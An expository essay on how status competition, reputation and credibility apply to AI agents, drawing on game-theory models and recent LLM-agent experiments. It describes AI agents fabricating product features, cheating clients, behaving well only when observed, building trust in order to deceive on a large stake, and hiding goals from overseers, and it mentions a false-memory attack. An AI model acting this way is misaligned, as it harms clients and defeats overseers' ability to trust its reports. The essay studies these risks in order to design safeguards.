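Families with the same wants and wealth can behave differently under a different custom. In what Cole and colleagues call the aristocratic arrangement, a man inherits his father's rank regardless of wealth and marries the woman whose place corresponds to his. If he marries anyone else, his descendants drop to the bottom permanently. A richer suitor of lower rank may tempt a woman, but she refuses if she cares enough about the rank her son would lose. Saving more therefore doesn't lead to a better marriage, so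 families save only for consumption.

In the model, people in both societies want exactly the same things. A visitor might still attribute the difference between the societies to national character, and think one people ambitious and the other content.

The aristocratic custom is hard to sustain, though. People near the bottom have little rank to lose, so a family there with some money will gladly break the rule. By 1996 Cole and colleagues conceded that the arrangement survives only under quite restrictive conditions, and that another economist, Landsburg, had shown their original condition to be vacuous. Their revised version divides society into two classes. The lower class still competes by wealth, while the upper class matches its members at random and expels anyone who marries outside it. Upper-class members therefore have no reason to compete with one another and a strong reason to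 keep the rule. This version is easier to sustain if the upper class is rich enough, because nobody can then offer its members enough extra consumption to make up for expulsion.

### A contest for one contract

The same logic works without marriages or generations. Suppose two AI agents value only finished work, and a client will give the one with the higher rating a contract that lets it finish 100 more units. Either agent can raise its rating by one point for each unit of work it gives up, for instance by putting that effort into chasing favourable reviews. Both choose at the same time how much work to give up, and the loser doesn't get that work back.

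Economists call this an all-pay auction, and *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) analyzes how rational bidders behave in one. Neither agent can settle on a fixed amount. If one always spent 40, the other would spend 41 and win. If one always spent 100, the other would spend nothing, and the first could have won the contract by spending 1. With two equal rivals there is exactly one equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither agent can improve on alone. In it, each agent picks its spending at random, with every amount from 0 to 100 equally likely.

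To check this, suppose the rival chooses in that way. An agent that spends 30 wins 30 per cent of the time, so it expects 30 units of work from the contract, exactly what it spent. For any amount x up to 100, the expected net gain is 100 × (x/100) − x, or zero. Spending more than 100 wins for certain but uses more than the contract is worth. So each agent spends 50 on average and expects no net gain, and together they use up the whole value of the contract.

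Now suppose the client draws lots. A higher rating no longer improves either agent's chance of winning the contract, so neither spends anything, and each expects 50 units of work from its even chance. The agents' goals and abilities are the same as before.

Smaller changes to the rule also reduce the spending. If the client gives 60 units to the higher-rated agent and 40 to the other, only the difference of 20 depends on rank, and each agent spends 10 on average. If reaching a minimum rating takes 10 units and the client draws lots among all agents that reach it, each spends 10 and expects a net gain of 40. A client who learns something useful from ratings may prefer the minimum to a plain lottery. The example also assumes that chasing ratings produces nothing of value. If agents could raise their ratings only by learning to do better work, the client would get better work for the 100 units.

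Rivals compete hardest when they are equal, and many AI agents are about as equal as rivals can be because they are copies of the same model. Suppose instead that the contract is worth 100 units to one agent but only 60 to a less efficient one. In the equilibrium that Baye and colleagues describe for unequal bidders, the weaker agent spends nothing 40 per cent of the time, and the stronger gains 40 units on average after its spending. Their combined spending averages 48 units, compared with 100 if the contract were worth 100 to both.

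If both equal agents also have a status drive, each might value first place in the ratings, apart from the contract, as much as 20 units of work. While the client chooses by ratings, winning is then worth 120 and each agent spends 60 on average. An observer would have trouble telling these agents from the ones without the drive, which spend 50. If the client starts drawing lots, agents without the drive stop spending, while agents with it still compete for first place and spend 10 each on average. An induced concern for rank depends on the rule for assigning rewards and can vanish when that rule changes, but a status drive persists as long as agents are ranked.

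This suggests that a client could find out which kind of agent it has by changing the rule and seeing whether the agent stops competing. The test would mislead if the agent expected other clients to keep using ratings, because it would then have reason to keep its rating up whatever this client did.

### Tournaments, and rank that brings nothing

Hopkins and Kornienko's *Which Inequality?* (2009) extends the analysis to a large population competing for a fixed set of prizes, such as university places or good jobs. Each person starts with some ability or wealth and divides it between visible performance and private enjoyment. The best performer gets the best prize, the next best gets the second, and so on. People in such a tournament act as though they wanted high rank, because ranking high is the only way to get a good prize.

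In a tournament, making the prizes more equal leads people in the low and middle ranks to put in less effort and leaves them better off, while making the competitors more equal leads the same people to put in more effort, because a little extra now moves each of them past more rivals. Hopkins and Kornienko note that research linking health and happiness to relative position has two possible explanations. People may care about rank in itself, or important rewards in life may be allocated by something like a tournament. They favour the tournament explanation but say their analysis of inequality would also apply to people who care about rank in itself, so conduct inside a tournament can't show which explanation is right.

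Laboratory experiments can in principle separate a concern for status itself from a concern for the benefits it brings. Ramalingam (2009), in *"Endogenous" Relative Concerns*, objects to the instrumental account on the grounds that people show a concern for status even in single encounters, citing experiments by Ball and Eckel and by Ball and colleagues. A worker might watch a colleague's performance closely because it affects a future promotion, but a laboratory subject in a one-off encounter has no promotion to gain, so future gains can't explain the concern.

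Truyts (2010), in *Social Status in Economic Theory*, surveys other evidence that people value status for itself. In one study, respondents chose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, then made similar choices about other things. For some of these, up to 80 per cent preferred to have less as long as it was more than others had. Respondents chose this way most often for attractiveness and intelligence, and least often for vacation time and workload. Dominant vervet monkeys have on average 50 per cent more serotonin, a chemical that affects mood, in their blood than others in their group, and a monkey's level rises when it becomes dominant after researchers remove the old leader. Truyts accepts both accounts and suggests that the direct taste for status may be an emotional shortcut to the benefits that status usually brings.

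The experiments are strong evidence against the claim that people want rank only for what it gets them. The models still show that a concern for rank can arise without a taste for it, whether or not humans have that taste. If anything, the experiments sharpen the contrast between people and an agent indifferent to rank, since the subjects kept caring about rank when it no longer affected any outcome.

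### How far this carries over to AI agents

These models show that an AI agent could compete for rank without a status drive. It will do so if rank decides who gets something it needs, if it can raise its rank by its own efforts, and if it chooses means that serve its goals. The models can't establish how often these conditions will hold for real agents. That depends partly on the rules people set, some of which already favour high rank. *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) mentions leaderboards, competitive arenas, task-bidding systems and content-ranking pipelines.

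*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to an experiment on the rule itself. The researchers had four leading language models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, debate a series of questions. In some debates, they told the models that only one could win and that the loser would be removed from the platform. Another language model then scored the contributions for boasting, alarmist language, attacks on rivals and flattery. On open-ended research questions, the score was 0.25 without the threat and 1.15 with it. On questions with checkable answers, it rose only from 0.07 to 0.19. When the researchers added a judge who gave fair, task-focused comments, the score on the research questions fell to 0.55.

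This pattern fits an induced concern for rank, which grows when losing has worse consequences and shrinks when the feedback rewards something else. But the prompt described a contest for survival, so the models may only have been acting out that scenario.

Other results look more like a taste for rank. Ramamoorthy and colleagues had eight models choose how to allocate points to themselves and a peer. In one version, a model could take 5 points while the peer got 7, or 4 while the peer got 1. Two other options gave the model still fewer points but a larger lead. A model that cared only about its own points would take the 5. Some models gave up points to reduce the peer's advantage, while others took the most they could get. The researchers told the models whether they were ahead or behind, which may have suggested that the gap mattered, but no contract or other reward depended on it. The models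 that gave up points resemble the people in the one-shot experiments more than the families in the marriage model. They may have picked up the habit from human writing, as the critics of premise 1 suspected.

*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) examines deference between two copies of a small OpenAI model. The copies rated the sentiment of film reviews, saw each other's ratings and could then revise their own. When Barkett introduced one copy as a senior expert and the other as a junior trainee, the trainee moved towards its partner's rating in 59 per cent of trials and the expert in only 24 per cent. When the partners differed in ability, giving the weaker one a senior title made no difference. The models responded to rank, but the experiment gave them no chance to seek it.

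*MemeEconomy* (2026) gives a reason not to assume that rank effects are common. Ten agents competed for karma, a running score, and each knew where the others stood. They made harmful choices at almost the same rate above the median position (37.2 per cent) as below it (37.8 per cent), whereas agents anxious about their place might be expected to behave worse when losing. Nine of the ten would have finished with more karma if they had made no harmful choices, so these choices were a poor way to gain rank, whatever the agents' reasons for making them.

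## Reputation: when a good record restrains an agent and when it tempts one

Clients can reward good conduct by coming back, without ranking anybody. This gives even an agent with no rivals and no interest in admiration a reason to treat clients well, because a good record brings it future work. The future gains an agent can expect from its good record are its reputational capital, which it can preserve or spend like other kinds of capital.

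### What a good name is worth

Suppose an agent earns 10 in each round of honest trade and has a discount factor of 0.9, so it values a gain one round away at 90 per cent of the same gain now, a gain two rounds away at 81 per cent, and so on. Honest trade is then worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. The agent could instead cheat its clients, take 60 at once and never trade again. Since 100 is more than 60, it deals honestly, even if it takes no pleasure in its clients' good opinion.

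Even a patient agent should discount later earnings if it sees a one-in-ten chance each round that its operator will switch it off. With a discount factor below about 0.83, honest trade is worth less than 60 and the agent cheats. An agent capable enough to do without clients would have no future trade to lose, however patient it was.

Honesty also yields more only because clients remember the cheating and can recognise the cheat. Suppose the agent can drop its name and come back in the next round under a new one, earning 5 a round because nobody knows it yet. The new name is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 in the round when it starts, or 45 today. Cheating then yields 60 + 45 = 105, which is more than honesty yields.

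The margin is thin, so a registration fee of more than 5 would reverse the result. So would a rule that keeps new names idle for two rounds, since cheating would then yield only about 96. The agent is deterred by how much more business its old name brings than a new one would.

### Cheap pseudonyms

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, model how easy name changes affect a whole community. Many players with finite lives are repeatedly paired at random. They can change their names and occasionally make mistakes. Much cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from players with established good names. This deters cheating because a cheat who returns under a new name has to accept that treatment again. In the example above, the dues are the gap between a newcomer's 5 a round and an established agent's 10, which is slightly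 too small to deter cheating.

Honest newcomers are treated as badly as returning cheats, because nobody can tell them apart. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium in their model sustains significantly more cooperation than this one. A community that lets members discard their records therefore can't avoid treating some honest people badly.

This is a problem for the earlier suggestion of a guaranteed minimum of trust for new AI agents, because a more generous minimum reduces what an agent loses by cheating. If newcomers in the example earned 4 a round, cheating would yield 96 and the agent would stay honest, but at 5 it would cheat. *Social Norms for Online Communities* (2011) examines the same trade-off for a designer choosing the starting rating in a rating system. Giving new members the highest rating produces the most welfare, but it stops members from leaving and rejoining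 with a clean record only in limited cases.

A lasting name on one platform can also mean nothing elsewhere. *How online misinformation works* (2025) points out that anonymous speakers don't damage their reputations by saying something false, while people who post under a pseudonym have a reason to protect its reputation on the platform where others will meet it again. The damage need not follow them off that platform. By the same logic, an agent that works in ten marketplaces under ten unconnected names has ten separate reputations, and it can sacrifice one without harming the other nine.

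### A better record means more to steal

So far the cheat has taken 60 no matter how good its record was. In practice, clients entrust more to an agent with a better record, so a good record also increases what the agent could steal. *Tempting the Agent*, by Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, models this. In the model, an agent's record combines its average rating with the amount of evidence behind it, since five stars from three clients should attract less business than five stars from three thousand. The record determines how much money the agent handles in each round. An honest agent keeps a small fee on that money every round, while a cheat keeps a large share of it once and then continues with a damaged record or a new name.

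The agent deals honestly as long as

fee + β × V(record kept) ≥ loot − forfeited stake − cost of restarting + β × V(record after cheating)

Here β is the discount factor, and V is the value of all future business to an agent with a given record. The full model also subtracts from the left side the cost of doing good work and of tying up money in a stake. In the restart example, the left side is 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100 and the right side is 60 + 0.9 × 50 = 105.

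A better record raises both the value of staying honest and the gain from cheating. Suppose there is no stake and records change slowly. Let f be the fee and θ the share a cheat can take, both per unit of volume, and let β be the discount factor. Each unit of volume is then worth f/(1 − β) to an honest agent and θ to a cheat. Improving the record therefore makes cheating more tempting if θ is larger than f/(1 − β), and strengthens the reason to be honest if θ is smaller.

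In the model's baseline, the fee is 6 per cent of the volume an agent handles each round, and a thief gets 70 per cent. With a discount factor of 0.9, honest business is worth 60 per cent of the volume, which is less than the thief would get. Suppose that setting up again after a theft costs 5, and that the new business is too small to matter. An agent handling 20 a round would net 9 by stealing and 12 by staying honest, so it stays honest. An agent handling 100 a round would net 65 by stealing and 60 by staying honest, so it steals. The tipping point is a volume of 50, so an agent could deal honestly for years and then steal because its good record had brought it more business. A more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.95, values honest business at 120 per cent of the volume and would not steal however good its record became.

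Gatta and colleagues then add a stake. The agent deposits money in proportion to its volume and forfeits it if it cheats. In the example, a stake of 20 per cent reduces the gain from theft from 70 to 50 per cent of the volume. Honest business is worth 60 per cent, so cheating is no longer worthwhile for agents of any size. The agent can't use the deposit elsewhere, though. If this costs it 3 per cent of the deposit each round, the value of its honest business falls to 54 per cent, which still exceeds the gain from theft.

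Stakes become less useful as they become more expensive to hold. Once the cost per round exceeds 1 − β, a larger stake reduces the payoff from honest business by more than it reduces the payoff from theft, and at high volumes it can increase the temptation to cheat. Gatta and colleagues show that when records change slowly, this never pushes an honest agent into cheating, provided the fee still exceeds the cost of the stake. They leave open what happens when it doesn't. They also find that larger stakes never lead honest agents to work harder and may lead them to work less, because the extra business that good work attracts is worth less to them. A high rating can also lead an agent to work less, since an agent near the top has little to gain from raising it.

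The outcome also depends on how much of the record survives misconduct. If the agent keeps its name and its long history of reviews, one very bad review does limited damage. When Gatta and colleagues solved the model numerically, cheating was generally profitable in fewer situations if the cheat had to start again from nothing. Taking a new name helped the cheat in the restart example and hurts it here, but in both cases the agent compares the business it has with the business it could still get after cheating, under whichever name it would then have to use.

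The model also applies to human sellers, but Gatta and colleagues had in mind systems such as ERC-8004, a 2025 proposal for public registries on the Ethereum blockchain that list AI agents and their reviews. Such a registry gives an agent a lasting identifier without necessarily linking it to a person or company that a victim could sue. Gatta and colleagues have not yet tested the model on data from markets that use such registries.

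### Eight conditions for a reputation to work

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, think the problem goes deeper than cheap names. They argue that reputation can't discipline agents built on language models at all. In their account, reputation is a loop. Others observe what an agent does, reward or punish it, and enter the result in a record under its name. The record decides who will give it work next, and the agent adjusts its conduct accordingly. They list eight conditions for this to work:

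1. The identity persists, so that old ratings apply to whoever now bears the name.
2. Behaviour is continuous enough for past conduct to predict future conduct.
3. The same parties keep dealing with the community.
4. Both the agent and the community remember.
5. Third parties can see what the agent did, or get reliable reports of it.
6. The agent is sensitive to sanctions.
7. A new identity is expensive.
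8. Others see what happens to cheats and learn from it.

According to Hu and colleagues, four features of language-model agents undermine these conditions. First, such an agent consists of a model, written instructions, tools and a store of memories. Its operator can replace any of these and keep the agent's name, so a rating earned by one model can pass unnoticed to a worse one.

A model's character is easy to change. Research has found that assigning a model a persona can make its output up to six times as toxic, and that therapy-style conversations make a model drift faster from its trained character. A model may also behave well during tests and differently afterwards, so even a long record may show only how the model behaves when observed.

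Using a model does not change its internal parameters, so what happens to an AI agent in one session affects the next only if somebody stores a note. The operator can edit or delete the note, and outsiders can forge notes. One attack planted false memories with a 98 per cent success rate.

Anyone with access to an agent can copy it. An operator can delete an agent with a ruined reputation and start an identical one within seconds. A fraudster can do thousands of small jobs honestly in a few hours to earn a good rating, then use it to cheat on one large job.

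The paper's title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has several distinct personality states with memory gaps between them. Courts have never settled which personality state should be held responsible for a crime or a contract. Hu and colleagues consider AI agents a harder case because the agents don't even share a body.

Much of this problem comes from how people currently register agents, and they could register them differently. Hu and colleagues propose binding an agent's identity cryptographically to its exact configuration, so that any change to the model, prompt, tools or memory triggers a new evaluation and resets the reputation. They want this as part of a system of constant monitoring that would replace reputation, but it would also ensure that a rating applied only to the configuration that earned it.

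Resetting an agent's record when it is updated can make cheating more profitable than honest trade. In the earlier example, suppose cheats can't change their names, but each round there is a one-in-five chance that an update wipes the record, after which the agent earns a newcomer's 5 a round. Honest trade is then worth about 68 instead of 100, because the agent expects to lose its good record anyway. Cheating is worth about 92 instead of 60, because a wipe will erase the bad record too. A registry that resets agents often would therefore need a second, longer-lasting record in the name of whoever made the updates.

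### Whether a sanction has to hurt

The sixth condition bears most directly on agents without a status drive. Hu and colleagues write that "exclusion must hurt", because a punishment doesn't deter an agent if it changes nothing inside that agent. Their evidence comes from people. Social exclusion activates a brain region that also responds to physical pain, and gaining a good reputation activates the same reward circuits as gaining money. People will pay to punish cheats they will never meet again. Patients who have lost the bodily feelings that normally guide decisions make disastrous social choices even though their reasoning is intact.

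All of this describes how people come to respect sanctions. The agent in the restart example has no feelings, and it refrains from cheating because 100 is more than 60. It needs only to want something that future trade would bring, and to foresee that cheating would end the trade. Elsewhere in the paper, Hu and colleagues require only that a bad reputation impose costs that "alter future behavior or constrain participation". Exclusion constrains participation whether or not it hurts. Clients who read the record stay away, which protects them even from an agent that learns nothing from losing their business, as long as it can't return under another name.

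Companies have no bodies but still guard their good names, which seems to contradict the claim that reputation requires feeling. Hu and colleagues answer that shareholders, executives and employees suffer on the company's behalf. They do, but a shareholder who presses for a safety recall is usually trying to avoid a future loss, so foresight also explains much of a company's concern for its reputation.

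Still, foresight requires more than the ability to calculate. The agent has to care about something beyond the present session, know that its conduct will go on record, and connect the two when it chooses. The patients could reason about consequences and still made ruinous decisions. Hu and colleagues describe a "virtual jail", in which an agent reads in its context that it has been punished, produces contrite sentences, and forgets everything at the next reset. Three experiments from 2026 help show whether current models can do better.

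### Foreseeing gossip

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents play a game in which giving could benefit the giver only through reputation. In each round, agents met in random pairs, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor could give up a small amount so that the recipient gained a larger one, or keep everything. Roles alternated, and no pair met twice, so a recipient could never repay its donor. In one version, the recipient then sent all the other agents a public message about the donor, in one of five tones ranging from praise to harsh criticism.

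Suppose everyone refuses to help an agent that others have reported for refusing. Let c be what the donor loses by giving, b what the recipient gains, and β the value of a payoff one round later relative to the same payoff now. An agent that always gives loses c now, gains b in the next round, and continues to alternate, which is worth (βb − c)/(1 − β²). An agent that refuses gets nothing from then on. Giving is therefore at least as good as refusing when β is at least c/b. Without gossip, nobody learns who refused, so refusing is always better. Cooperation also fails when agents know which round is last, at least among perfect reasoners. Nobody has a reason to give in the last round, so earning a good reputation in the round before it is useless, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

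The researchers ran each of eight models five times in a game that the prompt described as endless, with a discount factor of 0.99. The table shows the percentage of rounds in which donors gave.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0 | 100 |
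| o4-mini | 0 | 98 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 73 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 |

Results for the three models with the lowest scores under gossip varied a lot between runs, but the overall effect is large. When the prompt instead specified a fixed number of rounds, the models built for step-by-step reasoning mostly refused to give even with gossip, as the theory predicts, while some of the chat models kept giving. Lowering the discount factor also reduced giving, especially among the reasoning models.

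This is good evidence that foresight can make agents behave well. Judging by the scores, each agent made only four decisions as a donor, so the endless future was only described in the instructions. In the groups running DeepSeek's reasoning mode, no donor ever refused, so no agent had to be excluded before it behaved well.

The design made foresight easy, though. The prompt described every agent as "self-interested, far-sighted, rational" and told donors that the recipient's message would stay in a permanent log for all future agents to read. It is unclear whether the agents would have thought about their records without this help.

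The content of the record mattered too. Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a bare 1 or 0, and giving dropped sharply when the agents had no agreed meaning for the two signals. Even with an agreed meaning, several models gave less than they had with full messages. In another test, the researchers added an agent that never gave, and the others helped it less as reports about it accumulated. Two attackers who praised each other and slandered everyone else still did worse than the honest agents in most cases.

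### Buyers who come back anyway

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, studied a market more like car repair or medicine, where the seller knows what the customer needs and the customer does not. For each set of conditions, they simulated 15 markets in which four sellers and four buyers, all run by GPT-5.1, traded for 16 rounds. Each buyer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and a cure was worth 10. The full treatment cost the seller 6 and cured both kinds, while the cheap one cost 2 and cured only small problems. In the least regulated version, a seller could give the cheap treatment to someone with a big problem and bill for the full one.

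In half the markets, sellers kept the same labels, so buyers could remember how each had treated them but couldn't warn one another. Sellers whose prompt told them to maximise their own payoff gave the inadequate treatment to every buyer with a big problem, whether or not buyers could recognise them. Sellers with no stated objective did so in 99.8 per cent of cases when buyers couldn't recognise them and 86.7 per cent when they could. In an earlier laboratory experiment with people, which used nearly the same design, the figures were 73 and 64 per cent.

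The sellers' instructions mattered far more than their records. Among sellers told to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, the rate of inadequate treatment was below 5 per cent with or without recognisable labels. Among sellers told to maximise the joint payoff, it was below 7 per cent.

Buyers sometimes did worse when they could tell sellers apart. When sellers were self-interested, the buyers in a market earned about 160 in total over the 16 rounds if they couldn't tell sellers apart, and 55 if they could. They would have earned 102 by staying out of the market. When sellers had no stated objective, being able to tell them apart raised buyers' earnings from 103 to 184.

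The sellers hardly met any sanctions, so insensitivity to sanctions doesn't explain this failure. The buyers chose mainly by price, and once prices were low enough they kept buying, even at a loss. A record restrains an agent only if the people who can read it act on it, and these buyers mostly did not. The game also had a known last round, so theory predicts that a record only one buyer can see will not restrain a self-interested seller. The endless game with gossip had neither weakness.

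### Penalties that agents notice

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether an agent has to feel a penalty, and it uses the word "felt". Its merchants were language models that wrote competing product listings and could invent features the products lacked. Instructions to be honest had little effect. Under competitive pressure, merchants told to be honest still fabricated 63 to 80 per cent of the features they added.

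The simulated marketplace had no way to check sellers' claims and relied on complaints, some of them mistaken. The researchers designed a rating penalty that applied only to complaints beyond the usual level of mistakes. It was harsher for highly rated sellers, because the researchers assumed that buyers check trusted sellers less closely and so complain less often when those sellers lie. Under a uniform penalty, sellers with good records would then have lost less by lying, which is another way a good record can tempt an agent. Honest sellers kept all their sales under the new rule but lost between 4 and 11 per cent of them under the other penalties.

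To find out what changed the merchants' conduct, Yang and colleagues compared four groups over six rounds:

- One group faced no penalty and received no extra text.
- Another faced no penalty but received a general note inviting it to reflect.
- A third received the same general note and faced the penalty.
- The last faced the penalty and, after its rating had fallen, received a pointed note. This reminded the merchant to watch its rating and sales and to reconsider whatever might have reduced them, without mentioning honesty.

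The penalty with the general note barely changed how much the merchants lied. With the pointed note, stored in the merchant's memory for the rest of the run, the share of fabricated features fell by 57 percentage points for Gemma-3-27B and 62 for Llama-3.3-70B, both openly available models. It fell by 17 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, both of which lied less to begin with. When the note was not stored, merchants started fabricating features again whenever their ratings recovered.

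Explaining the rule in advance worked much less well than the pointed note. When the prompt in every round included an explanation that fabrication would lower the rating and then sales, merchants wrote about correcting themselves in 27 to 69 per cent of rounds, but about half the features they added were still false. With the pointed note, between 6 and 31 per cent of added features were false.

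This counts against the simplest version of the reply to Hu and colleagues. These merchants could describe the consequences of lying, but they kept lying until they had lost sales and something drew their attention to the loss. This does not show that the loss had to hurt, since the merchants only received a lower number and a sentence about it. Stored text was enough to carry the lesson from one round to the next, although the virtual jail suggests that a lesson cannot carry over once the context resets. A stored note is fragile because the operator can delete it, though human resolve is often fragile too.

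Part of the effect may also come from the wording of the note. Yang and colleagues report that when the note appeared in every round, merchants became more honest even if lying carried no penalty. They treat this as compliance, so they sent the note only after a real fall in the rating. It is still unclear how much of the remaining effect is a response to lost sales and how much is the same compliance.

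None of the three experiments tests for a status drive, because the researchers supplied the motives. In the gossip experiment, they told every agent to care only about its own payoff. Erlei and Meub prompted one group of sellers to be self-interested and two more groups to care about others, and the merchants' prompts pressed them to win sales. A merchant that valued its stars for their own sake would have protected them even when they had no effect on sales, but none of the experiments included a group whose reputation had no such effect.

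### Whose reputation it is

In the experiments, each record belonged to a single agent with a fixed purpose. Outside the laboratory, clients may attach a bad record to the running copy that cheated them, to the model behind it or to the company that supplied it, and the record would affect the future of each differently.

A running copy of an AI model, usually called an instance, may exist for a single job. If it cares only about that job, the prospect of a poor rating after it shuts down will not restrain it, however well it reasons.

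A model lasts longer than a single instance, since thousands of instances may run on it for months. These instances could protect the model's reputation together if they all wanted something that depended on it, but instances working for different clients may have quite different goals. An instance's view of what it is may also matter. Hu and colleagues cite experiments by Douglas and colleagues in which changing the boundary of an AI system's identity, from the single instance to the underlying model or the persona, altered its behaviour as much as changing its goals did. Developers could perhaps use this to give instances a stake in what happens to later ones. Hu and colleagues doubt that it would produce a stable self, but an instance might not need one to have a reason to protect the record.

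The company that develops or operates an agent has a legal identity, a bank account and customers it hopes to keep. Suppose it runs 1,000 instances under one name, each earning 10 a round. If one instance cheats, the company gains an extra 50, but if clients then abandon the name, it loses future business worth 90,000. The company therefore has a strong reason to watch its agents and to retrain or withdraw any that cheat, even if the agents themselves cannot foresee or feel anything.

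Hu and colleagues accept that holding the operator responsible works for today's commercial services, but expect it to work less well as agents hire other agents and the human at the end of the chain understands less of what they do. Some agents on blockchains already control their own funds with no human owner. Hu and colleagues discuss a proposal by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib to create "algorithmic corporations", legal entities that people own and AI systems run. Such an entity could own property, so it could also lose property because of a bad record.

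A name shared by many instances protects much better against one instance cheating than against all of them cheating together. If all 1,000 instances cheat in the same round, they take 60,000 and can still earn 45,000 under a new name, for a total of 105,000, compared with 100,000 from honesty. This is the original restart example multiplied by a thousand. A deposit of 6 for each instance, forfeited if it cheats, would reduce the total to 99,000 and make honesty the better choice again, provided the money cost almost nothing to set aside.

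## Trust and credibility: being believed by those who cannot check

A client who can easily check an agent's work hardly needs to trust it. If an agent adds up a column of figures, the client can add them up again. But a client who can't visit a factory on another continent has to believe the agent's report that it is in good condition or do without the report.

Suppose a false report would cost the client 1,000, and the client thinks there is a one in twenty chance that the report is false. The expected loss from relying on it unchecked is 50, so the client will pay for an inspection if it costs less than that. Otherwise, the client will rely on the report or drop the project. If the client fully believes the agent, the agent avoids both the inspection and the dropped project, so credibility is most useful to an agent where inspections are expensive or impossible.

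People often cannot check the work of AI agents because agents produce it faster than people can review it. Open source projects, which publish their code and let outsiders propose changes, met this problem early. Chiang (2026) argues in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that these projects now lack the capacity to review and a careful way of managing permissions.

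Winning trust is different from deserving it. An agent deserves trust if it would treat the people who depend on it well. An honest newcomer may deserve trust and not get it. A contributor to xz, a compression tool found on many Linux systems, won trust without deserving it. He or she sent in useful changes for about two years and became a maintainer, who could approve and release code, before hiding a backdoor in the tool. The attackers behind the Shai-Hulud worm stole honest developers' credentials and released malicious code through their accounts. Chiang points out that both attacks came from accounts that people already trusted.

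For an agent that seeks trust only as a means, deserving trust is one way to gain it, and usually the easiest way where people check often.

### Friends and enemies

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models a client who must decide whether to rely on an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser may be a friend, who wants what the client wants, or an enemy, who gains what the client loses. Both kinds would make the same promises, so an adviser can become credible only by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. An enemy can do that too, and Sobel describes when it benefits from using its reputation to deceive the client.

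Suppose an adviser answers five small questions, each worth 1, and then a large one worth 10. The client gains the stake by following a true answer and loses it by following a false one, and learns the truth after each question. An enemy gains what the client loses and loses what the client gains. If it lies on the first question, it gains 1 and the client never listens again. If it answers the small questions truthfully and lies on the large one, it loses 5 and then gains 10, ending 5 ahead. It therefore answers the small questions as a friend would. It would lie at once only if the large question were worth less than 6.

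Both sides know which question is the last. In the gossip games described earlier, perfect reasoners did not cooperate when they knew which round was last. Here the adviser is still honest early on because the client doesn't know the adviser's motives. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) had already used a small doubt about players' payoffs to explain why reputations matter in games with a fixed end.

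### What five true reports are worth

How much should a client learn from a run of true reports? Suppose the client starts at even odds that the adviser is a friend, friends always tell the truth, and enemies tell the truth 80 per cent of the time. A friend is certain to give five true reports in a row. An enemy does so with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The client's new estimate is therefore

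P(friend) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.33) ≈ 0.75

If enemies always tell the truth at this stage, the 0.33 becomes 1 and the estimate stays at 50 per cent, however long the run is. The table shows the estimate, in per cent, under other assumptions.

| How often enemies tell the truth | After 1 true report | After 5 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 67 | 97 | over 99 |
| 80 per cent | 56 | 75 | 99 |
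| 95 per cent | 51 | 56 | 74 |
| always | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The same five reports can justify near certainty or no conclusion at all, depending on how an enemy would have behaved in the same circumstances, which the client has to guess. In the example with the large question, every enemy tells the truth on the small ones, so the client reaches the large one knowing no more about the adviser than at the start. Following the advice is then an even bet with 10 at stake.

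Mistakes make friends even harder to identify. If friends get 5 per cent of their reports wrong, five true reports raise the estimate to only about 70 per cent, and one false report lowers it from 50 per cent to 20 instead of to zero.

A more suspicious client learns more about the adviser. In a shorter version of the example, there is one small question and one large one, and the client starts with only a 25 per cent belief that the adviser is a friend. If every enemy told the truth on the small question, the client would still be at 25 per cent and would ignore the large answer, so the enemies would have given up the small stake of 1 for nothing. If every enemy lied, a true answer would prove friendship, so any one enemy would do better by telling the truth. In the stable pattern, one enemy in three tells the truth on the small question. A true answer then raises the client's belief to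 exactly 50 per cent, and the client follows the large answer one time in five. The client's suspicion leads the other two-thirds of enemies to expose themselves by lying over a small stake.

The client can also choose how fast to raise the stakes. Suppose each question is worth less than twice the one before. An enemy that lies on a question worth 4 gains 4. If it tells the truth and lies on the next question instead, it loses 4 and then gains less than 8, so it ends up with less than 4. The same is true at every step, so the enemy lies on the first and smallest question.

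This defence assumes that helping the client hurts the adviser. An AI agent with an unrelated aim may lose nothing by giving good advice, and may earn a fee for it. It can wait until the largest question to mislead the client, however gradually the stakes rise. An indifferent adviser is therefore harder to detect this way than a hostile one.

### Final goals behind shared means

An AI agent that keeps a firm's books might want the accounts to be right, want computing power for a project of its own, or want to pass the firm's plans to a competitor. With any of these goals, it will do the work well in the first few months, because it wants access to the accounts, a good knowledge of the firm's systems and the finance director's confidence. From this conduct the director can infer only that the agent has some goal that access, knowledge and confidence would serve, which is true of nearly every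 goal.

Bostrom predicts that agents with very different goals will pursue many of the same means, which makes it hard to infer an agent's goals from the means it pursues. An agent with very ambitious goals may spend almost all of its observable life gathering knowledge, resources and goodwill, because its plan needs a lot of each. Penalising visible signs of a bad goal might remove the goal, or it might lead the agent to pursue the same goal in a way the overseer doesn't recognise.

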